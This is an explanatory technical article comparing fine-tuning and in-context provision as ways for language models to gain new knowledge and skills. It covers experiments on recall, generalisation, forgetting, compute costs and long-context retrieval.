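# Fine-Tuning and In-Context Provision as Ways for a Language Model to Gain New Skills

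## What fine-tuning changes and what context changes

People often want a large language model to handle material it wasn't trained on, such as a new regulation, a company's procedures or an unfamiliar piece of software, and they can supply that material in two ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the material, which changes the model. In-context provision puts the material into the text the model reads when it is used and leaves the model unchanged. Either can lead to the right answer to a given question, but they differ in what they store, how long it lasts, who pays for it and what the model can do with the material afterwards.

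### Weights, tokens and the context window

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The leading models have more than a trillion of them, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning as a service. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

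The weights get their values in pretraining, a first round of training on tens of trillions of tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The model learns the facts it can recite as a by-product of this training.

The context window is the text the model can draw on while it writes a response, including the response itself (Anthropic, *Context windows*). It holds the question, the conversation so far, any instructions from the application and any attached documents. Current flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* (Anthropic, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*). Many people can use the same weights at the same time, each with a different context window.

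### The two formulas

Write x for a question, y for an answer and θ for all the weights together. The model gives each possible answer a probability, p(y | x; θ). Fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights θ*, and the model then answers from

p(y | x; θ*)

In-context provision keeps θ and adds some material c to the input, so that the model answers from

p(y | x, c; θ)

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, also sort techniques for improving AI agents by whether they change θ or the context. A few methods change neither. Activation steering, which *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) lists alongside fine-tuning and in-context learning, edits the intermediate values that a model computes while producing its answer.

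Providing information in context involves no training. The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a definition placed before a question changes the probabilities of everything that follows. The resulting change in behavior is called in-context learning.

Fine-tuning does need training, and it usually continues the next-token exercise on a chosen set of examples. The quantity to reduce is the loss. For pairs of a prompt x and a desired answer y, it is

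L(θ) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where the sum runs over every token yₜ of every answer in the training set. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The training program works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the total, moves the weight a little that way, and repeats. With plain documents in place of pairs, x drops out and every token of the document becomes a target.

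The loss in the formula falls when the model reproduces the wording of the training text, but it doesn't measure whether the model can draw conclusions from that text. Because every answer comes from the same weights, training on one subject can also disrupt the model's answers on others. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on new documents lowers performance on skills from earlier training, and that similar drops occur with common countermeasures, such as additional penalties or replaying old examples.

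### Ways of changing the weights

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a second model as large as the original. An adapter avoids that by training a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A model's weights sit in large matrices. Where full fine-tuning would alter a matrix W₀ directly, LoRA uses

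W = W₀ + BA

and trains only B and A, two long thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. The width they share, the rank, sets the size of the adapter. For a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, a full update alters about 151 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 4 trains 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original stood. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file to store per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

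Hu and colleagues found that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried, but later results are more mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites experiments on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction-following but not for continued pretraining on large bodies of text. Thinking Machines found that adapters equalled full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if they covered all layers of the network, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers. The adapters fell short once the data exceeded what they could hold. A handful of new facts is far below that limit, so if a well-configured adapter fails to learn them, the cause is probably something other than its size.

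Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it doesn't need example answers. The model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. This can update all the weights or only an adapter. Each score carries very little information, roughly one bit by Thinking Machines' estimate, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. By comparison, even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about three million weights. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to teach an arbitrary new fact, because the model has to produce the fact by chance before any score can reinforce it. It suits skills that the model already manages some of the time.

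### Ways of filling the context

The simplest material to put in a context is a few worked examples, each a question with its answer, from which the model picks up the pattern. A document gives the facts or rules directly. When the relevant collection is too large for the context window, or changes too often to paste in by hand, retrieval automatically searches for passages that match the question and adds them to the input. Unlike pasting in a document, retrieval can fail because the search misses the right passages. Skill files are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) loads for certain kinds of task.

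In all these cases θ stays the same, but the model may not make good use of what is in the window. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that models still overlook material in the middle of a long input and that irrelevant passages still distract them. It also notes that knowledge stored in the weights becomes outdated as the world changes.

### One definition by both routes

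Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented an operation called addiplication for a set of made-up news items in *New News*. The addiplication of x and y is (x + y) · y, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28. Their multiple-choice question offers 28 and three wrong answers, 7, 12 and 24. A person guessing from the name would get 7 by adding or 12 by multiplying.

In-context provision places the definition in the input before the question. The model substitutes 3 and 4 into the rule and does two steps of arithmetic that it had already learned. If the question is asked again in a new session without the definition, the model goes back to guessing from the name.

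Fine-tuning starts with building training data. In the simplest version that Park and colleagues tried, each training example is a short conversation in which a user asks for news about the topic and the assistant replies with the definition. The loss covers only the assistant's tokens. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 on 1,024 such conversations per news item, making four passes through the set. For their largest model, with 32 billion weights, an 80-megabyte adapter held the fifteen news items of one subject area. The model then receives the question about 3 and 4 without the definition, so whatever it needs must come from θ*.

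*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to preparing for a closed-book exam, in which the model answers without the relevant material in context. In-context provision makes the exam open-book by supplying that material. An experimenter can also give a fine-tuned model the open-book exam.

### What remains, and who pays

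| Route | What it stores | After the session | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | A complete new set of weights | The change affects every later use of those weights | The trainer, before first use |
| Adapter | A small file of added weights | The change returns wherever someone loads the file | The trainer, before first use |
| Text in the prompt | Nothing outside the conversation | The effect ends unless someone supplies the text again | The user, at every request |
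| Retrieval or skill file | Text outside the model | The text stays, and acts only when something loads it | Whoever maintains the text, then the user at every request that loads it |

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. Someone who has written a lesson down benefits only on the days when they look it up, whereas someone who has absorbed it can always use it. The "memory" of many current assistants works like a diary, because the assistant writes a note in one conversation and the application inserts it at the start of the next. Xu and colleagues do not conclude that notes are inferior. A frozen model can apply quite an abstract rule from a note, and people can inspect, correct or delete a note far more easily than a change in the weights.

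Every turn of a conversation sends the whole window through the model again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 where the provider can reuse text it has already processed. A 100,000-token manual therefore adds 80 cents to a request, or 2 cents on reuse. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a training price of $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, so one pass over the manual would cost about 4 cents. But a recipe like that of Park and colleagues, with 1,024 conversations per item and four passes, would cost about four thousand times as much, or roughly $180. The models are too different for these figures to show which method is cheaper in general. That depends on how often people will use the material and how much repetition the model needs to learn it.

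Outside customers have little choice between fine-tuning and context for some of the strongest models. Anthropic's standard interface for developers does not currently offer fine-tuning, and OpenAI is closing its own service. According to OpenAI's notice, quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only through January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model, so skills added by fine-tuning last only while the model is hosted.

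### Four kinds of gain

"Learning" the new material can mean several things, and the two routes need not do equally well at all of them.

- Factual recall is giving back what the material states. The test question is "What is addiplication?", and the answer is the formula.
- Reasoning from new facts is reaching an answer that the material does not contain. The number 28 appears nowhere in the definition. Nor does the fact that order matters, though it follows at once, since 4 and 3 give 21.
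- Procedure is carrying out a task of several steps correctly and in order, on cases the model has not seen, as a clerk does who follows an office's rules for handling a claim.
- Tool use is choosing an outside program, calling it in the right form and acting on what comes back. Another of the invented news items announces that numpy, a library for numerical computing, now accepts the word "dim" where it used to require "axis". A model that has gained tool use writes working code with the new word, which is more than being able to report the announcement.

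Recall requires the model only to reproduce the statement, while the other three require it to use the statement. Plain fine-tuning trains recall directly, because minimizing the loss makes the statement's text more probable. A model could in principle recite the formula and then compute with it, and Park and colleagues let their models write out their reasoning before answering. Even so, models with at least 3 billion weights scored well with the news item in context and poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. Success with the item in context also depends on abilities the model already has, here addition and multiplication, so part of what looks like a new skill may be elicitation, in which the context brings out an existing skill.

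Someone who wants dangerous help from a model can fine-tune it or give it information in context. A developer can respond with knowledge-access safeguards, which limit what the model knows or can look up, or with capability-modification safeguards, which limit who can change its weights, what data they can use, or what effect the changes can have. Which kind prevents more harm depends on how much fine-tuning and context can each add to a model's abilities, and on whether blocking one method leaves the other available.

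## How to compare the two routes fairly

Researchers have compared fine-tuning with in-context provision many times and reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison. Some studies used different models or different amounts of material for the two routes. Others barely trained the fine-tuned model, or tested it on questions it might have seen in pretraining. Scores can also mislead, because the same number can mean different things for the two routes.

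### Matching the models

Around 2022, several studies concluded that a model generalizes better from examples in its context than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models did well on questions like those in their training data but often failed on questions designed to expose shortcuts. However, the evidence came largely from comparisons between unequal models. Si and colleagues (2023), for example, compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa-large, which is about 500 times smaller. The amount of data also differed, since they gave GPT-3 only a few examples in its context but fine-tuned the other models on full training sets.

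Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, repeated the comparison using the same models for both routes. They gave seven OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights, 16 examples each by either route. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. To expose shortcuts, they tested the models on pairs of sentences that share most of their words. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that relies on word overlap will predict that it does.

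On ordinary test questions, the two routes scored about the same. On the shortcut questions, with examples from a dataset called RTE, the 6.7-billion-weight model scored 12 percentage points higher when fine-tuned than when given the examples in context. At 13 billion weights the lead was 11 points, and at 30 billion the routes were nearly level. Yet the largest model with examples in context beat the smallest fine-tuned model by 11 points, so comparing only those two would have led to the earlier conclusion again.

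In Mosbach and colleagues' tests, scores on both routes varied widely with the choice of the 16 examples, and OPT's context window was too small to hold 32. The fine-tuning scores also depended on which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, the researchers kept. Smaller models did better on the shortcut questions when the researchers picked the checkpoint by its score on those same questions. A user would need some labelled questions of this kind to do that, though 50 were enough in this study.

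### Enough training and enough data

Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, found a large advantage for examples in context over fine-tuning on puzzles with a hidden shortcut, such as an arithmetic expression in which a zero always cancels a long term. On a puzzle about relations between objects, the model Yi-6B scored 98.0% with at most 32 examples in context and 52.5% after fine-tuning on 1,600. But Yin and colleagues made only one pass through the training set, or 200 weight updates at eight examples per step, whereas Mosbach and colleagues made 40 passes. Part of the gap may therefore come from undertraining. Fine-tuning also beat context on the arithmetic puzzles for four of the seven models.

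Which route works better can also depend on the number of examples. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2 models on 23 tasks that were hard for the language models of 2022. With 30 examples per task, the 9-billion-weight model averaged 57.1% with examples in context and 52.8% after fine-tuning. With about 150 examples, the in-context average was almost unchanged at 56.6%, while the fine-tuned average rose to 69.7%. Combining the two, by fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples and supplying examples again at test time, gave 68.7% with 30 examples per task and 78.7% with about 150.

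Fine-tuning also requires choosing the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of passes through the training data, and researchers often make these choices using a large set of labelled examples that they don't count. Bornschein and colleagues avoided this by testing the model on every example before training on it.

### A language no model has seen

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires a precisely specified task, equal resources for both routes, and a score that means the same for both. Public datasets make it hard to specify the task precisely. On MNLI, a 2018 collection of sentence pairs, they found that Qwen-2.5-7B, released in 2024, did much better than other models by either route, possibly because its pretraining data included MNLI. They therefore invented languages whose strings follow an artificial grammar and have no meaning.

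A grammar is a set of replacement rules. Here is a fragment of one of theirs, in which each alternative has probability one half:

- A14 becomes A11 A10 A12, or A10 A11 A12
- A10 becomes 3 1, or 1 2 3
- A11 becomes 6 5, or 6 4 5
- A12 becomes 9 8 7, or 8 7

Starting from A14, one choice gives A11 A10 A12, and three more turn that into 6 5 3 1 8 7. This block has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A complete string contains five or eight such blocks. A string of five blocks takes 23 choices, so any particular one has a probability of about 1 in 8 million. A model therefore can't do well on new strings by memorizing old ones.

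Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They gave both routes the same strings, from 1 to 1,024, and no instructions. For fine-tuning, they made 50 passes and used the best one. For in-context learning, they listed the strings before the test string, tried repeating the list up to 16 times, and used the best result.

### Telling correct strings from near-misses

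Ghosh and colleagues test whether a model has learned a language's rules by comparing correct strings with near-misses, which differ from a correct string by one added, deleted or replaced symbol. They argue that a falling loss on new strings from the language, which means the model assigns them higher probability, doesn't show that it has learned the rules, because the loss falls on incorrect strings too.

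The table applies the test to the fragment above, with invented losses per symbol.

| String | In the language? | Loss after fine-tuning | Loss with examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 653187 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 64512387 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3165987 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 653287 | No, 2 replaces 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6412387 | No, a 5 is missing | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 31659877 | No, there is an extra 7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

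Pairing each of three correct strings with each of three near-misses gives nine pairs. After fine-tuning, the correct string has the lower loss in every pair except 3165987 against 653287, for a score of 8/9, or 0.89. With examples in context, it has the lower loss in only five pairs, for a score of 0.56. The average loss on the correct strings is nevertheless lower in context, at 0.47 against 0.63, so comparing loss alone would favor the in-context route even though it is worse at distinguishing correct strings from near-misses.

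This score is the AUC, short for area under the curve. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, nevertheless defend loss as a common measure. They start from one model and count the bits that each route saves on new material:

gain = log₂(probability afterwards / probability before)

If a string's probability rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the gain is 2 bits, whichever route produced it. The average gain provably equals the information stored about the test item, plus a "prior repair", minus any information the model stores but fails to use. Prior repair covers improvements such as learning that every string consists of digits, which a model can do without learning the grammar. Ghosh and colleagues' test does not count this improvement, because near-misses consist of digits too. AUC is the better measure of whether a model has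 learned the rules, while bits saved better reflect how well it predicts.

### What the models learned

In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, every model fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512, scored above 0.99 on the language it was taught. In-context learning scores varied much more between model families.

| Family | Average AUC, fine-tuning | Average AUC, in context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
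| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Opt | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The fine-tuning averages include runs with up to 1,024 strings, while the in-context averages stop at 32, the most that every model's context window could hold, so the columns don't measure the gap between the routes. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its advantage grew as the number of strings rose. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

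Newer or larger models weren't always better at learning in context. Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B beat Mistral-12B. Ghosh and colleagues wrote two grammars in digits, in letters and in tokens that are rare in pretraining data, then tested Qwen-2.5-7B on all six combinations. Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on all six. Changing the symbols affected in-context learning more than changing the grammar did, and the rare tokens gave the worst results. In-context learning seems to depend on what the model learned about the particular symbols in pretraining, while fine-tuning can make up for gaps in that knowledge.

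Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on altered languages, with one to five rules changed. In the nearest one, a block that had read 1 2 3 would read 1 3 2. The two routes scored about the same, and both did well only on the nearest language. This is weak evidence that the routes generalize equally well, because learning the original rules perfectly wouldn't lead a model to prefer strings that break them, and the altered rules can't be inferred from the examples it was given. On MNLI, where the unfamiliar questions came from other genres of text but the task stayed the same, fine-tuning still scored higher.

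### What a test of syntax leaves out

Strings of meaningless digits contain no facts to recall and nothing to reason about, so the fine-tuning lead applies to learning a pattern from many examples. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) directly tested the separate question of whether a model can draw conclusions from new facts. In the digit experiment, the models also had to infer every rule from examples, which leaves out one of the main strengths of in-context provision, that a user can simply state a rule. Park and colleagues, for example, defined addiplication in one line.

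The choice of models and training methods also limits the findings. No model had more than 13 billion weights, and none had been trained to follow instructions. Ghosh and colleagues used only full fine-tuning, without adapters, and didn't search widely for the best learning rates. They expect larger models to do better on both routes, but they didn't test this.

### Equal accuracy, different rules

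The two routes can reach the same score in different ways. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Confavreux, Singh and colleagues gave Llama3-8B pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Each pair is a point on a square grid, and a straight line divides the grid into two classes, arbitrarily named "Baz" and "Rud". The model had to infer the line from labelled points. It received the same points in the same order under both routes, up to 200 per class, and the researchers then tested it on all 10,000 pairs.

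Accuracy rose at a similar rate on both routes, but the errors differed. With few examples in context, the model tended to extend an example's label along its row or column. It was also biased toward the diagonal, as if it were judging which of the two numbers was larger. When the true line lay at 30 degrees, the line implied by the model's answers was too steep, and at 60 degrees it was too shallow. This bias was weaker with fine-tuning.

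The order of the examples could also mislead the model. When the labels in the context strictly alternated, the model gave every new pair the label that came next in the sequence, regardless of its numbers, even when the pair's correct label was in the context. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, its middle layers sorted the inputs into two tight clusters, one per label. With examples in context, they kept more of the differences between individual pairs. LoRA adapters reduced the clustering but didn't remove it. Losing these differences might explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize poorly, since a new task could depend on them, but the evidence is only a correlation. Ghosh and colleagues found that strings that were difficult with one route tended to be difficult with the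 other, but this agreement weakened as the number of examples grew.

### Why equal compute is hard to define

Ghosh and colleagues gave the two routes equal data but not equal computation, because fine-tuning uses most of its computation in training, while in-context provision uses extra computation for every question. If training takes C units of computation and then saves s units per question, the savings equal the training computation after C/s questions. The same calculation applies when training replaces tool descriptions that would otherwise take up tokens in every request.

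*ML-Agent* (2025) applies this formula to an agent that carries out machine-learning projects. Preparing the agent cost $322.81, and it typically took a few thousand runs to recover that amount through savings compared with agents that relied on prompts alone. About two thirds of it, $214.47, was spent collecting example runs from another model, which a count of training computation would leave out.

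The computation saved per question by leaving out worked examples depends heavily on caching, the reuse of text that the model has already processed. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) gives figures for Llama3.1-8B answering a school mathematics question. The question alone takes 3,180 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations). Adding eight worked examples raises that to 29,350, or to only 3,340 with caching. The cache takes up memory, 216 megabytes compared with 25 for the question alone.

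Suppose someone instead fine-tunes the model on the same eight examples, about 1,530 tokens, for 50 passes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, or about 3.7 million GFLOPs in total. If the fine-tuned model answers equally well without the examples, fine-tuning uses less total compute after about 140 questions without caching, or about 23,000 with it.

The comparison also depends on the length of the material. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) points out that the computation needed to read a context grows with the square of its length, while the computation needed for fine-tuning grows in proportion to the amount of data. Caching avoids repeating that first reading, but the model still has to process the stored text when answering each later question. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) estimates that the computation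 per later question grows roughly in proportion to the length of the cached text.

Discarded training runs use compute too. Bornschein and colleagues tried 15 combinations of learning rate and number of passes, three of one and five of the other, for each fine-tuned model they kept. Saying that two routes used equal compute therefore means little without specifying the number of questions, whether caching was used and whether the discarded runs count.

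## Recalling new facts

The most basic test of whether a model has learned a new fact is to ask it a direct question about that fact. Fine-tuned models often fail this test, and can fail it even after memorizing, almost word for word, a document that contains the fact.

### Memorized but not retrievable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, demonstrated the problem with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on hundreds of passes through the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with the same questions about the other half. The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the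 test questions correctly.

This happens because a model learns to predict each word from all the words before it. One of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger, works at Meta. By the time the model has to predict "Meta", the text has already given her birth date, university and subject. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta, without connecting Meta to her name. It may then fail to answer a question that gives only her name.

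To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. The classifiers identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the text stated it, when their accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Birth dates, which always came right after the name, were easier to recall, with the classifiers reaching 33% accuracy.

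When each biography appeared in five versions, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered 96.6% of the questions. They answered 41% with rewording alone, and 70% when the same sentences were shuffled five ways. Once the order varies, only the name always precedes the employer, so the model has to link the two. Repeating a single version more often didn't help, even for a larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times.

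Those models were trained only on biographies, but ordinary models show a similar pattern. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the source Wikipedia pages for 3,449 obscure questions. Most of these pages were probably in the model's pretraining data already, but it had retained few of the answers.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
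|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Training on the pages, repeated | 16% |
| Training on paraphrases | 26% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Training on Active Reading texts | 66% |
| The right page in context, no training | 66% |

In Active Reading, the model proposes its own ways of studying each page, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a fact to related ones, and then writes training texts that follow them. Each method generated about 4 billion words, so volume doesn't explain the differences between them. Coverage doesn't explain them either, since the generated questions contained slightly more of the tested answers than the Active Reading texts did. Lin and colleagues think the explanation is the variety of the texts.

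Training tied with in-context provision partly because the 8B model makes poor use of text in its context. With the right page in context, an instruction-tuned 70B model answered 91% of the questions correctly. On questions that required finding information in company filings, the 8B model scored 85% with the document in context and at most 66% after training.

### Which facts fine-tuning can teach

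Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, asked why fine-tuning teaches a writing style so much more easily than facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose knowledge ended in November 2023, on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. After 40 passes through the articles, it correctly answered 11% of questions such as what the heat index was in Iba, in the Philippines, on April 28, 2024 (53 °C). They also fine-tuned versions of the model to write in ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal. Another model matched the responses to the right tone 96% of the time.

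To find the cause, they built 350 datasets, fine-tuned nearly 700 Gemini 1.5 models on them, and gave each model six kinds of test. Each dataset contained 20, 200 or 4,000 invented facts. The facts were numbers (such as how many yellow cards a referee had shown), categories or emotions, and they concerned real people and things, fictional ones, or a character the model was to play. The training text presented them as questions and answers, conversations, encyclopedia articles or worked reasoning, with about 10,000 characters per fact in every format.

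Training on question-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning problems, while articles were among the worst training formats. Accuracy was generally higher when the test resembled the training data, but models trained on question-answer pairs beat models trained on articles even at filling in a blank in an article.

Numbers were harder to learn than categories. When asked how many people had donated to a campaign, one model answered 912 instead of 578, and such errors nearly always had the right order of magnitude. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though training increased in proportion. It made little difference whether the facts were about the outside world or the model's own character. The Wikipedia experiment had therefore combined several unfavorable conditions. It trained the model on articles,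 included hundreds of facts, many of them numerical, and tested them with direct questions.

Zhao and colleagues kept only test items that the model answered correctly in five out of five attempts with the relevant information in context. This ensured that every item was answerable, but their results therefore can't show how often in-context provision fails. Question-answer pairs were successful, but they are limited in practice because someone has to decide in advance which facts are worth writing questions about.

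### Events after the training cutoff

Events after a model's pretraining ended are a cleaner test of new knowledge. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, ran a similar comparison on events of 2024, but their questions require combining facts, so they test more than recall.

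| Test and model | Untrained | Trained on articles | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on question-answer pairs | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 events, Mistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | – | 87.5% |
| 2023 events, Llama-2-7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | – | 58.5% |
| 2024 events, Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | – | 81.3% | 65.4% |
| 2024 events, Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | – | 83.2% | 67.2% |

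In both studies, training on articles helped little and retrieval helped a lot. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage worked better than training on the original text, but still far worse than retrieval. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval didn't help. Mistral-7B with retrieval scored 83.0% after training on paraphrases, less than with retrieval alone.

The high scores that Yang and colleagues report for question-answer training are harder to interpret. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so the training may well have covered the tested facts. The fine-tuned models also got practice at choosing among answer options. The same kind of training raised Mistral-7B's score from about 35% to 80% on school science questions, whose subject matter was probably in its pretraining data. Much of the gain may therefore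 come from getting better at multiple-choice tests.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, compared retrieval with training on plain text, using the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. They measured the share of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's response. For rarely mentioned subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44% untrained, 47% after training and 55% with retrieval. For well-known subjects, training and retrieval both raised the score from 60% to 63%. The training figures come from the best of several training methods and stages, so the comparison favors training.

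The loss fell steadily in these experiments, but the models learned facts after one pass and forgot them after a later one. When Mousavi and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights for 100 passes on just the main pages, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. A user therefore can't tell from a falling loss when to stop training.

A model can score better on recent events without recalling them. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested six small models on events that happened after all of their additional training text was published. The models improved by an average of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as on recent events in general. Newer text may make a model better at guessing what happened without teaching it about the event itself.

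### Damage to old facts

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model worse at recalling old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already recall them. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts with ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of known and unknown facts.

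The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number it learned. Of the questions that the original model had always got right, a version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% correctly when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Early stopping avoids most of this loss, but by that point the model has learned few of the new facts.

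Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a way to reduce this trade-off. In their main experiment, a small Qwen model learned about 95% of 8,000 new facts, but its accuracy on old facts that weren't in the training data fell from 93% to 78%. They then penalized the model for moving away from the answers it gave early in training. This cut the drop to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

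Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model forgot old facts because it was running out of room. If so, any large set of new facts should have pushed out old ones. But even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting when they were attached to random identifiers. Facts about invented but realistic names did cause forgetting, and the model forgot more as it learned more of them. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, for instance, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The forgetting seems to come from interference between similar names, which is hard to avoid because most useful facts concern names that resemble others.

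Some of the lost knowledge remains in the weights, and examples in the prompt can elicit it. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on known facts and another on unknown facts. On new questions, the copy trained on unknown facts scored 28.3%, and the other scored 40.3%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the scores rose to 41.6% and 43.5%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to about 2.

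### When context fails

A retrieval system usually cuts documents into short passages, ranks them by similarity to the question and gives the model the top few. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that cutting documents can split the evidence between passages, and that a fixed number of passages may not include all of it. One passage might contain "she resigned in May", for example, while the person's name is in the passage before it.

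Mousavi and colleagues measured how much such misses lower scores. On rarely mentioned subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55% when the system searched all 9,171 pages, 65% when it searched only the 100 main pages, and 70% when the researchers supplied the right page. Poor retrieval therefore lowered the score by 15 points, while training on the pages had raised it by only 3.

Putting everything in the context window avoids a separate search, but the model has to find the relevant passage itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a question and a large set of documents and asked it to identify the relevant ones. Its first choice was right 95% of the time with 500 documents and 16% of the time with 10,000.

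In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Their retrieval test hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 out of 100 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but 49.7 over the whole range up to a million. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3. Since these are averages over many lengths, the scores at a million tokens were probably lower still. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5% of its overall score, which also covers tasks such as reasoning and understanding code.

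Models can also have trouble with shorter inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points across 26 models when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents didn't mention. For Llama 3.3 70B, that rate rose from 42% to 54%.

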